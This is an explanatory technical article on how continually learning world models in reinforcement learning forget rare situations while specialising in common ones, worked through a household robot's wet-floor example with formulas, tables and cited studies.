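# How continually learning world models specialise in common situations and forget rare ones

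## What the predictor learns and what counts as forgetting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by acting and receiving rewards. Some of these agents also learn a predictor, usually called a world model. This is a neural network that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. An agent that keeps learning while it works trains this network on its own experience. Most of that experience comes from a few common situations, so the predictions for rare ones can get worse even while the average error falls.

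### The agent and its predictor

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and enters a new state $s_{t+1}$. The rule or network it uses to choose actions is its policy, and the record of one step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition.

For example, a household robot might carry dishes from a dining room to a kitchen. Its state contains its position, speed and a sensor reading of the floor ahead. Its actions set the speed of its wheels, and it earns reward for every dish that arrives unbroken. Nearly all its time steps happen on dry floor. Occasionally somebody mops the kitchen, and the robot's wheels slip on the wet tiles, so it takes much longer to stop. The wet floor is a rare situation, meaning a region of states and actions that makes up a very small share of the agent's recent experience.

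One way to use a predictor is to plan with it. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that samples many possible courses of action, each $H$ steps long, and lets the predictor supply the state that follows each action. It then scores each imagined course by

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H Q(s_H, a_H),$$

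where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards and $Q$ is a learned estimate of the reward still to come after the last imagined step. The agent carries out the first action of the best-scoring course. If the robot's predictor is wrong about wet tiles, the mistake enters this sum at the first wet step, and every later imagined state builds on it.

Other agents use the predictor to train their policy. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose policy acts in the real environment, trains the world model on the collected transitions, and then trains the policy on steps that the world model has imagined. This lets the policy learn by trial and error without taking more steps in the real environment, but it can also learn habits suited to conditions that exist only in the predictor.

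### The training loss and where its weights come from

Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make its predictions $f_\theta(s,a)$ match what happened next. A standard loss is the expected squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\,\big\| f_\theta(s,a) - s' \big\|^2 .$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $d$ is the visitation distribution, which gives how often each state and action occurs under the agent's behaviour. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, use this loss, except that their model predicts the difference between the current and next states, which makes the predictions more stable. Their model is a linear regression on randomly generated nonlinear features of the state and action, whereas most world models are neural networks. The models that Kessler and colleagues study learn by reconstructing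 observations from a compressed internal state, so their loss looks different, but it is also an average over the agent's own experience.

Let $p$ be the share of steps on wet floor. Then the loss splits into

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{dry}} + p\,L_{\text{wet}} .$$

With $p = 0.001$, cutting the dry-floor error by 0.001 lowers the loss about as much as cutting the wet-floor error by a full 1.0. No engineer chose that exchange rate. It follows from where the robot drives. If the policy learns to wait in the hall until the tiles dry, $p$ falls further and wet-floor mistakes weigh still less, although the tiles are as slippery as before and a dropped plate costs the same. (Many agents train on a store of past transitions, a replay buffer, in which case $d$ mixes old behaviour with new.)

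### What an average hides

Suppose common situations make up 99.9% of steps, and further training gives the following errors.

| | Share of steps | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rare situation | 0.1% | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Average over all steps | 100% | 0.10 | about 0.052 |

The average error has nearly halved, so the training curve shows an improvement, even though the error on the rare situation has grown twentyfold. That error adds only 0.002 to the new average, and it would have to reach about 50 to return the average to its starting value. On a test set with equal numbers of common and rare steps, the average error would rise from 0.10 to about 1.03.

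Specialisation is the concentration of a model's accuracy on the situations that dominate its data, at the expense of others. Testing on a random held-out sample of the robot's steps does little to reveal it, because the sample has the same mix of common and rare situations as the rest of the data. If steps were independent draws, more than a third of 1,000-step samples would contain no wet-floor steps. Wet-floor steps are clustered on mopping days, so the chance of a sample containing none is even higher.

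### Four different faults

A wet-floor error of 2.0 has at least four possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The robot may never have learned the situation well. Perhaps it crossed wet tiles four times in its first month, and its predictions for them were poor from the start. In that case, later training did not cause any forgetting.

The robot may instead have learned to predict wet floors and then forgotten. Suppose it spent its first weeks in a house where somebody mopped daily, and its wet-floor error fell to 0.10. It then moved to a carpeted house and kept training, and a year later its error on those same tiles is 2.0. This is catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of accuracy on earlier data caused by training on later data. The physics of the tiles stayed the same, but the mix of inputs changed. A change in which inputs occur, while the correct answer for each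 input stays the same, is called covariate shift. Sun and colleagues build their test problems this way, with tasks that all share one set of dynamics but differ in the rewards and in the regions the agent visits. In their tests, an agent that trains naively in a second room loses almost everything its model had learned about the first. New data causes errors on old data through interference, which is a change in predictions for one situation caused by a weight update made for another.

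A dynamics change alters the correct prediction. For example, the owner fits the robot with rubber tyres, and it now stops on wet tiles in half the distance. The network's old predictions are wrong, even though its weights haven't changed. Retraining will fix them but raise the error on last year's wet-floor recordings. On a chart, this rise looks the same as forgetting, although the network has become better at predicting how the robot moves with its new tyres.

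Whether a case is covariate shift or dynamics change can depend on the sensors. If the robot's floor sensor detects moisture, a wet tile is an unusual input with its own correct prediction. Without that sensor, wet and dry tiles look identical, so the same input has two correct predictions, depending on whether the tile is wet.

Finally, a network that has trained for a long time can lose plasticity, meaning it becomes slow to learn anything new, including about wet floors. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two classes of photographs apart, with 1,200 training images. They tested the network on each task immediately after training on it, so the score did not depend on memory of older tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, which is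 about what a linear network achieves.

It is less clear how much this would affect a household robot. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that such benchmarks switch tasks abruptly. When they blended each task into the next, the networks lost much less of their ability to fit new training data and to generalise from it. Houses mostly change gradually, so the photograph experiment may overstate the danger, though Liu and Mou's experiments, too, used image and text tasks rather than world models.

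Saved copies of the network, known as checkpoints, help to tell the four apart, as do old recordings.

| Fault | Error on old wet-floor recordings | Error on new wet-floor steps | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned well | High from the start | High | No earlier checkpoint does better |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Low, then high | High | An earlier checkpoint still predicts new steps well |
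| Dynamics change | Low until the network retrains | High until the network retrains | Earlier checkpoints fail on new steps too |
| Loss of plasticity | Any | High and slow to fall | A freshly initialised network learns faster from the same data |

One robot can have several of these faults at once. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a formula that splits a learner's error between two of them, forgetting and implasticity. The paper defines forgetting as information about the future that the learner held a moment ago but that is no longer in its internal state or its latest observation. Implasticity is useful information in the latest observation that never enters the internal state. The split is exact for supervised learning, but its simplest form assumes that each input is independent of everything before it. That assumption fails for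 a robot whose next position depends on its last action.

The causes may also overlap more than the symptoms suggest. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces forgetting and loss of plasticity in language models to the same process, in which a weight update for one piece of text alters the prediction for another. Over long training, these updates also reshape the network's output layer, which weakens the learning signals that later pass through it. Restoring that layer brought back part of the lost ability to learn. The result may not carry over unchanged to world models, but it is a reason not to treat the rows of the table as unrelated problems.

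### History of the term

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small neural network sums involving the number one, then sums involving two, and found that it forgot the first set as it learned the second. A further experiment, closer to a classic study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, gave the same result, and Roger Ratcliff soon found similar losses in networks of various types and sizes. French (1999) notes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that McCloskey and Cohen's paper and Ratcliff's generally get the credit for alerting connectionists, the researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks, to the problem. Older papers often use the term "catastrophic interference" for the same thing.

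### Measuring what remains

The simplest measure of forgetting is a retention ratio,

$$\text{retention} = \frac{m_{\text{final}}}{m_{\text{own}}},$$

where $m_{\text{own}}$ is a score on some situation at the end of the period in which the agent trained on it, and $m_{\text{final}}$ is the same score after all later training. A value of 1 means that nothing has gone. For errors, where lower is better, the fraction has to be turned over: the robot whose wet-floor error went from 0.10 to 2.0 has a retention of 0.05.

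In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained an agent on small grid-world puzzles one after another. Without stored experience, the agent earned a return (total reward in an episode) of 0.96 on the first puzzle. After it learned a second puzzle, its return on the first fell to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12 in three runs, giving retention ratios of 0, 0.28 and 0.125.

Whether a predictor seems to have forgotten depends heavily on the score used. In a longer sequence of four puzzles, with every past transition kept for training, Nijjer also scored the predictor by itself. The score was the mean reward it predicted at steps where the agent truly succeeded, minus the mean it predicted at steps without reward. On the puzzle that the agent forgot in every run, retention of this score was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so the predictor had lost essentially nothing. The agent had still lost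 most of its skill on that puzzle, with returns ending at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. Three runs of a small agent in toy worlds are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are enough to show that a falling return does not prove that the predictor has forgotten. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern, writing that when an agent trains every part together, it is unclear whether a failure lies in the policy, the value estimates or the world model. They therefore chose an agent design that trains the model separately.

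A retention ratio also doesn't show whether the robot learned anything in the first place. A robot that never learned about wet floors, and still knows nothing about them a year later, has a retention of 1.0, so readers need the raw scores as well as the ratio.

Where training comes in distinct tasks, the usual measure is backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after the learner has finished task $i$, and define, for $T$ tasks,

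$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\big).$$

Each term is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after learning it. A positive result means learning later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones. A large negative result is catastrophic forgetting, though Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set no threshold for "large".

Their own results show why average accuracy should be reported alongside backward transfer. The learners were trained on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and saw each example once. A collection of small separate networks, one per task, finished with an average accuracy of 0.56 and backward transfer of zero. A single network with a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks finished at 0.55, but with backward transfer of −0.19. These figures imply that the single network averaged about 0.73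 on tasks it had just learned, well above the small networks' 0.56, and then lost that advantage as it learned later tasks. A network that saw all the tasks shuffled together reached 0.83, so the difficulty of the tasks alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

These measures are noisy in reinforcement learning. For one agent on three grid-world tasks, Kessler and colleagues found average forgetting of −0.11 (lower is better), with a standard deviation of 0.30 over 20 runs. With that much variation, a single run is weak evidence of whether such an agent forgets.

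The household robot experiences a stream of days, some with mopping, rather than a series of separate tasks. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) offers a more suitable measure of forgetting for such a stream, which it applies to the text memories of language-model agents. The measure compares accuracy on each experience right after the agent has processed it with accuracy on the same experience $t$ updates later, and averages the differences. Network weights can replace the text memory in the formula. The average must then include only wet-floor steps, because the more numerous dry steps would again dominate an average over all steps.

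## How an agent's own behaviour makes situations rare in its training data

How often the household robot meets a wet floor depends on how often somebody mops and on where the robot drives. As the robot gets better at delivering dishes, it changes its routes, which changes the data its predictor trains on. A situation can therefore become rare in the data even though it is as common in the house as before.

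### The loop from policy to data to predictor

In its first weeks, the robot drives almost at random. It crosses wet tiles at many speeds and angles, skids, breaks plates, and trains its predictor on all of these steps. As its policy improves, it learns to take a detour through a dry hallway whenever the floor sensor detects moisture, because fewer plates break that way. Fewer wet transitions now enter its replay buffer. The predictor still trains on steps from the hallway, and each update may shift its predictions for wet tiles. In the early weeks, training on the next skid would have reduced any resulting error, but the robot now seldom skids, so the error remains.

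The predictor's training loss is an average over the visitation distribution $d_\pi$, which depends on the agent's policy $\pi$. Changing the policy therefore changes the loss, even if each action in each state still leads to the same next state. Where $d_\pi$ is zero, the predictor can be wrong by any amount without raising the loss.

The predictor influences the policy in turn. If it wrongly predicts that the robot can stop quickly on wet tiles, the robot tries the wet route and skids, and the new transition corrects the mistake. If it exaggerates the danger, the robot stays away and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes this asymmetry for learned estimates of an action's future reward, where acting on an overestimate corrects it but correcting an underestimate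 takes exploration. Predictions about an avoided danger can also gradually become too optimistic, and the agent may then return to it and have the same accident again.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a Gridworld, a small maze in which an agent must find the shortest path around a barrier to a goal. The agent uses tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for each state and action. It starts with a random policy and explores widely, but as the policy improves, it increasingly keeps to the best paths. A neural network trained on this experience to predict the next state then makes errors in areas that the agent explored earlier but has recently neglected. Liu and colleagues count a prediction as an error if its straight-line distance from the true next state exceeds 0.05.

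Their figure shows where the errors are but gives no error counts, and the threshold treats a prediction that is off by 0.06 the same as one that is off by 0.6. They also chose it to motivate their own model, which fits all past data at every step. Still, it isolates the cause well, because the maze stays the same throughout and only the agent's behaviour changes.

The same thing can happen with more complicated bodies. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) plotted the states and actions that successive policies visited as they learned to control simulated robots. The dynamics were fixed, but the older policies' visits overlapped little with the current policy's. The plots use t-SNE, which flattens many-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map and distorts distances, so they don't measure how far apart the visits were. The range of visits may move as well as narrow.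 For example, a robot that has learned to run reaches new speeds and rarely falls over, so its new data contain few falls.

Control engineers met a version of this problem decades ago. In adaptive control, a controller estimates the parameters of a machine while operating it. As *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains, the estimates reliably reach the true values only under "persistent excitation", which means that the machine's inputs and outputs keep varying enough to tell the parameters apart. If the vector $\phi_k$ holds the measurements and commands at step $k$, there must be a window length $T$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that

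$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+T} \phi_k \phi_k^{\top} \succeq \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t .$$

In words, every window of data must contain a minimum amount of signal in every direction.

Good control can remove that variety. For example, suppose a machine's next output is $y_{k+1} = a y_k + b u_k$, where $u_k$ is the command and the true values are $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. Once the controller holds the output at 1, the command settles at 0.5, and every new data point repeats the equation $1 = a + 0.5b$. The wrong values $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ also satisfy it. If something then knocks the output to 2 while the command is 0, the next output will be 1, but the wrong values predict 0. *A Historical Perspective* cites work going back to 1977 on the bursts of large error that can occur in such systems when excitation is missing and disturbances are present. A bigger or better model would not help, because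 this one already has the right mathematical form and only two parameters, and the data don't determine their values.

### How few examples a buffer holds

A replay buffer weakens the loop by mixing older experience into the training data. Agents that learn from stored experience typically keep it in a first-in, first-out queue, according to *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Once the queue is full, each new transition replaces the oldest.

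Suppose that skids make up 1 in 100,000 of the robot's steps and occur independently of each other. A sliding buffer of 1,000,000 steps holds about 10 skids. One of 100,000 steps holds about one on average, but the chance that it holds none is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37 .$$

Each update uses a random batch of transitions from the buffer. With 256 transitions per batch, a skid appears about once every 390 updates, and about one in 13 gaps between skids lasts longer than 1,000 updates. When a skid appears, it contributes one of the 256 terms in the batch's loss. Batches from the smaller buffer include skids just as often on average, but they repeat fewer distinct examples. The smaller buffer may contain only one skid, at one speed and one angle, so the network trains on that same example repeatedly.

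Real skids come in clusters, which makes a buffer more likely to contain none. If ten skids happen on one mopping day, and such days fall at random about once per million steps, the chance of having no skids in the buffer rises to about 37% for the larger buffer and 90% for the smaller one. At ten decisions a second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving. A robot that drives eight hours a day therefore refills the larger buffer in three and a half days, so it discards the data from one weekly mopping day well before the next.

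In the next case, the robot skids ten times in its first million steps and then avoids wet tiles completely. The table compares a buffer that keeps only the latest 1,000,000 steps with one that keeps every step.

| Total steps so far | Skids in sliding buffer | Skids in unlimited buffer | Share of unlimited buffer | Updates per skid, unlimited buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 390 |
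| 2 million | 0 | 10 | 1 in 200,000 | about 780 |
| 10 million | 0 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | about 3,900 |
| 100 million | 0 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | about 39,000 |

The sliding buffer loses every example within a million steps. The unlimited buffer loses none, but uniform sampling draws them less and less often. Wang and colleagues express this dilution in terms of policies. After $k$ policies have each contributed to the buffer, uniform sampling gives each a weight of $1/k$:

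$$d_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_{\pi_i} .$$

If only the first $m$ policies ever skidded, and skids made up a share $q$ of their steps, skids make up a share $mq/k$ of the buffer. This share keeps falling as $k$ grows but never reaches zero. Other sampling rules can change these weights.

It's unclear how small a share of the training data a situation can make up before a predictor forgets it. Nijjer found almost no loss in a predictor that trained on every past transition from four puzzles. But that agent stayed on each puzzle until it had passed three rounds of tests, held every 2,000 steps, or had taken 150,000 steps. Even a puzzle it learned quickly would have supplied roughly 1% of the final buffer, a thousand times the share of skids in this example.

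### Where the narrowing comes from

As the policy improves, the data gradually narrows, as in the Gridworld. Designers often narrow it further by reducing exploration as training goes on. Under ε-greedy, a common exploration rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Lowering ε makes unusual actions rarer in the data even if the policy hasn't improved.

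Ostrovski and colleagues tested what happens when the data come from one fixed policy. They trained agents to play Atari games, then froze each agent and let it keep playing while an identical copy of its network trained on the resulting data. The copy started out playing as well as the original, but its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. In another version, the copy learned to match the returns that the frozen agent obtained. Its average error was low because it was accurate for the agent's typical actions, but it made large errors on unusual ones, and its play collapsed just as badly. These networks estimate future reward rather than predict the next state, so the results are only indirect evidence about world models.

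A change of task can abruptly narrow an agent's training data. In one of Sun and colleagues' test sequences, a simulated cheetah learns to run, then to jump, then to move backwards. Their agent also loses access to its old transitions at each switch, so its training data then contains no experience from earlier tasks.

Another example of the harm this kind of narrowing can do also involves a policy rather than a predictor. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) starts with a policy trained on 117 simulated manipulation tasks and trains it further on one new task. The longer this training ran, the worse the policy did on 20 of its earlier tasks, and carefully tuning the learning rate and training length did not solve the problem.

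A new task can also put familiar situations temporarily out of reach. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) gives an example with two states. A policy has learned to behave well in one state, but its new task begins in the other. While it learns there, the updates change a parameter that both states share, and the policy loses its earlier skill. The familiar state is rare in the data because the agent can't yet reach it, and it would reappear if the policy improved.

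The place where a robot works may limit the situations it encounters. A robot in a carpeted house meets no wet tiles, whatever its policy. Some designers treat this narrowing as an advantage. *ExpReS-VLA* (2025) argues that a deployed robot doesn't need to handle every object in its 970,000 training trajectories, only to be highly reliable with the objects around it. This argument is reasonable for objects the robot will never meet again, but it is weaker for situations that occur at the robot's site yet seldom appear in the data collected there.

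Designers can narrow the data further when they clean it. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how NUS-CLEAR, the winning team in a robot competition, adapted its policy to the site of the final. The team had about 1,000 demonstrations from an earlier stage but only about 100 from the new site. It removed the longest and shortest 5% of the new demonstrations, because the long ones often contained hesitation and the short ones were often incomplete. But some of the long ones may have shown recoveries from mistakes, which were scarce in the rest.

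NUS-CLEAR therefore tested its checkpoints on the excluded demonstrations and deployed the one with the lowest error. This was meant to stop training before the policy lost skills that the cleaned data no longer covered. The team's win doesn't show how much this choice helped, because its system differed from its rivals' in many other ways.

### What random actions can restore

Random actions directly offset a loss of exploration. When Ostrovski and colleagues raised ε, the probability that the acting agent takes a random action, a second network that learned only from that agent's data came closer to the agent's performance. Lowering ε had the opposite effect. Randomness in the environment did not help in the same way. When the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one, play became less predictable, but this added no new kinds of action to the data and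 made little difference to the second network.

Once an agent's policy has improved, random actions help mainly near its usual route. Suppose an agent has four possible actions and chooses one at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), so it takes any particular action its policy doesn't favour 2.5% of the time. If reaching a neglected area requires five such actions in a row, the chance of reaching it on a given attempt is $0.025^5$, or about 1 in 100 million. Random actions therefore cannot recreate the variety of early training, when the agent had no settled route.

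Random actions help even less after a change of task, unless the old situations lie close to the new route. Sun and colleagues take a more directed approach, rewarding the agent for returning to states that its old model predicted well. Neither method works if the site doesn't contain the situation at all. For example, if every carpet is dry, the robot can't find a wet one by exploring.

Randomness also makes the agent perform worse while it collects data. Ostrovski and colleagues note that a higher ε hurts the acting agent's own training because it makes precise control harder. For the household robot, the harm is greatest in the situations it has learned to avoid. To add ten new skids to its buffer, it has to skid ten times, and it could be carrying a tray of plates when it does.

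## How learning about common situations overwrites knowledge of rare ones

The household robot's predictor uses the same weights for dry and wet floors. One dry-floor update usually interferes very little with its wet-floor predictions, but the robot may make thousands of these updates between two skids. If most of them shift the wet-floor predictions in the same direction, the small changes add up and the predictor forgets what it learned about wet floors.

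### The effect of a single update

Let $L_c$ be the loss on common situations and $L_r$ the loss on rare ones. The gradient $\nabla L_c$ is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast $L_c$ rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance in the opposite direction, with a step size set by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_c(\theta).$$

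To first order, the loss on rare situations then becomes

$$L_r(\theta') \approx L_r(\theta) - \eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_r(\theta), \nabla L_c(\theta) \big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the products. If it is positive, similar weight changes reduce both losses, so the common update also improves the rare predictions. For example, learning on dry floors that a heavier tray lengthens the stopping distance probably helps on wet floors too. If the inner product is zero, a small step leaves the rare loss almost unchanged. If it is negative, the step that improves dry-floor predictions makes wet-floor predictions worse.

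*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) uses this formula to explain why some data streams cause more forgetting than others. It classes streams that switch between pairs of digits or groups of airlines as having negative inner products, while streams split by time tend to have zero or positive ones.

Rare steps also produce updates of their own. If they make up a share $p$ of the training data, the average change in their loss per update is about

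$$-\eta\Big[(1-p)\,\langle \nabla L_r, \nabla L_c\rangle + p\,\|\nabla L_r\|^2\Big].$$

The last term is the repair from training on the rare steps themselves. With $p = 0.001$ and gradients of equal length, the conflict outweighs the repair once the angle between the gradients exceeds about 90.06 degrees. The imbalance shrinks as the rare error grows, because a larger error usually produces a longer gradient and therefore a stronger repair.

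A similar calculation gives the change in the prediction itself. Liu and colleagues derive it for a network $f_\theta$ with a single output. If the loss is half the squared error, an update on a common input $x_c$ with target $y_c$ changes the prediction for a rare input $x_r$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(f_\theta(x_c) - y_c\big)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_r), \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_c)\big\rangle .$$

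A training step on a common situation changes the prediction for a rare one by the product of the learning rate, the error on the common step, and the overlap between the two inputs, meaning how much their predictions depend on the same weights. If either the error or the overlap is zero, the rare prediction does not change.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a predictor estimates how much the robot's wheels will slip from two input features, motion ($x_1$) and moisture ($x_2$). Its prediction is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The common input, a dry floor, is $(1, 0)$ and has a target of 0. The rare input, a wet floor, is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and has a target of 1.

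The predictor starts with weights of zero and trains on the wet floor until it fits exactly. Gradient descent can only move the weights along the training input, so they end at $(0.6, 0.8)$, splitting the predicted slipping between motion and moisture. The predictor then trains on dry floors, where its prediction of 0.6 is too high. These updates reduce the motion weight to zero but can't change the moisture weight, because the moisture feature is zero on every dry step.

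| | Weights | Dry-floor prediction (target 0) | Wet-floor prediction (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After fitting the wet floor | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| After fitting the dry floor | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| After fitting the wet floor again | (0.216, 1.088) | 0.216 | 1 |
| After fitting the dry floor again | (0, 1.088) | 0 | 0.87 |
| A solution for both | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

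The wet-floor prediction falls from 1 to 0.64, although no wet-floor data contradicted it. The model has enough capacity to represent both cases, since the weights $(0, 1.25)$ fit them perfectly. The dry-floor data correctly show that motion alone doesn't cause slipping, but they don't indicate that the moisture weight should rise to compensate.

The first-order formula misses the start of this process. When the wet floor fits exactly, the gradient of its loss is zero, so the formula predicts that the first dry-floor step will do no harm. In fact the step does a little harm, which gives the wet-floor loss a gradient that conflicts with the dry-floor one, and from the second step onwards the inner product is negative. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives a formula that covers the whole change. For a linear model that fitted the old data perfectly, a total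 weight change $\Delta$ raises the old loss by exactly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} \Sigma\, \Delta ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $x x^{\top}$ over the old inputs. Here $\Delta = (-0.6, 0)$ and the result is 0.065, which is half the square of the new error, 0.36.

The increase is zero only if the weight change leaves the predictions for the old inputs unchanged. In this example, the predictor could have moved straight from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.25)$, and the wet-floor prediction would have stayed at 1 throughout. Ordinary training on dry floors takes a different route because its updates contain no information about which directions preserve the wet-floor prediction.

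Störk shows that when a neural network has learned data perfectly, its forgetting of those data equals half the mean squared change in its predictions on them. This holds for any architecture, but the formula requires the network's predictions after later training, so it can't forecast forgetting. Forecasts that treat the network's features as fixed are unreliable in deep networks, where their correlation with actual forgetting drops to about 0.4.

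Returning to the wet floor repairs some of the damage. Each cycle of fitting the wet floor and then the dry floor multiplies the remaining wet-floor error by 0.36, so after five cycles it is about 0.006. The number of dry steps in each cycle does not matter, because once the predictor fits the dry floor exactly, further dry steps change nothing. This repair is unrealistically quick because it assumes that the predictor trains on each skid until it fits perfectly. If the predictor takes only one step per skid, with a learning rate of 0.01, it needs about 360 skids to reduce the error tenfold.

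### When forgetting is large

For inputs of length 1, fitting the common case changes the rare prediction by the overlap between the two inputs multiplied by the error that training removes on the common case. In the example both are 0.6, so the rare prediction drops by 0.36. If the overlap were 0.95 and the targets stayed the same, the wet-floor error would reach 0.90. With no overlap, there would be no forgetting. Greater overlap also slows the correction of this error. At 0.95, each cycle removes only about a tenth of the error, so reducing it tenfold takes more than 22 cycles, compared with between two and three at 0.6.

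Forgetting doesn't always grow with similarity, because two very similar situations often have similar answers. Learning one then nearly solves the other, leaving little error to drive harmful updates. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) predicts the least forgetting when tasks use separate features and the most when they share features but use them in conflicting ways. This fits earlier findings that tasks of intermediate similarity interfere more than very similar or very different ones. The pattern also depends on how often the agent returns to each task. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* describes earlier theory on linear models in which intermediate similarity was worst for tasks seen once, but high similarity was worst for tasks that kept coming back. The slow repair at an overlap of 0.95 is a small example of high similarity causing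 forgetting in recurring tasks.

Forgetting by this route also needs some remaining error on the common data. If the robot predicted every dry step perfectly, its dry-floor gradients would be zero and a million more dry steps would leave the weights alone. (Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each update, is an exception. It would gradually erode the moisture weight even with no error at all.)

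A real predictor's error seldom reaches zero. Sensor noise makes the next state differ slightly from even the best prediction. The robot may also still be learning its usual routes, or it may know them broadly but not the small differences between tile and laminate. As it learns these details, its average error falls, but each update can still disturb its wet-floor predictions.

Noise does limited damage in the two-weight model. A noisy dry step moves the motion weight slightly, but later dry steps pull it back towards zero, so the wet-floor prediction fluctuates but doesn't drift. A deep network's predictions may still drift, because its updates also change the features it uses to make them.

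### Interference inside trained networks

Recent work has measured these overlaps, mostly in networks other than world models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) studied agents learning ten Atari games with networks that estimate future reward rather than the next state. At several points in training, the researchers randomly sampled the training data and computed the cosine between the loss gradients of every pair of samples. A negative cosine usually indicates that learning from one sample interferes with the other, and a positive one that it helps. In networks with ReLU units, a standard choice, some pairs had cosines clearly different from zero.

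In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Lan and colleagues trained a ReLU network to reproduce a sine curve, then changed the target at one point from −1.0 to −1.5 and trained it on the change. The network learned the new value, but its predictions shifted along the whole curve. When the researchers replaced the ReLU units with ones that respond only to a narrow range of inputs, the change stayed mostly near the corrected point. This supports the idea that new learning overwrites old knowledge through shared features. Lan and colleagues have not yet applied their method to agents that learn a world model.

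The number of weights that change is a poor guide to the damage. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compares four copies of a base model, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different domain. Between 77% and 89% of the parameters barely moved, yet the domains still interfered strongly with each other. The neurons that changed most in each copy overlapped too little to explain the interference fully. In the two-weight predictor, learning about the dry floor likewise changes only one weight, but the wet-floor prediction also depends on that weight.

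An update meant for one case can also affect others that the model represents similarly. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) studies a language model learning to act as a shopping agent. When training made a failed sequence of actions less likely, it also made successful sequences less likely if the model represented them similarly.

Gradient angles alone can fail to predict interference. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) finds that gradients for reasoning and for tool use are nearly at right angles, whereas gradients within each skill are better aligned. The formula would then predict that training one skill has almost no first-order effect on the other, but the paper reports interference between them, mostly on questions that the model answers well using either skill.

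*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varies how much two tasks conflict. Identical tasks had aligned gradients and caused no forgetting, while opposite targets for the same inputs gave opposed gradients and the most forgetting. Between these extremes, the angle between the gradients varied much more, partly because one gradient can be very small near a compromise solution. The paper therefore treats the angle as a local diagnostic rather than a full theory of forgetting. Its most severe case corresponds to a change in dynamics, since the correct answers reverse. A more relevant test for a robot whose floors behave as they always did would keep the answers fixed and change only which inputs arrive.

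### A stream that changes only its order

Liu and colleagues ran such a test in 2024. Their networks learned the function $y = \sin(2\pi x^2)$ from a stream of inputs, and the function never changed. The inputs came from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre stayed put for a fixed number of steps and then moved at random. A correlation level $d$, between 0 and 1, set how strongly inputs resembled their neighbours in time. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the inputs over the long run, their spread around the current centre is

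$$\sigma\sqrt{1-d}.$$

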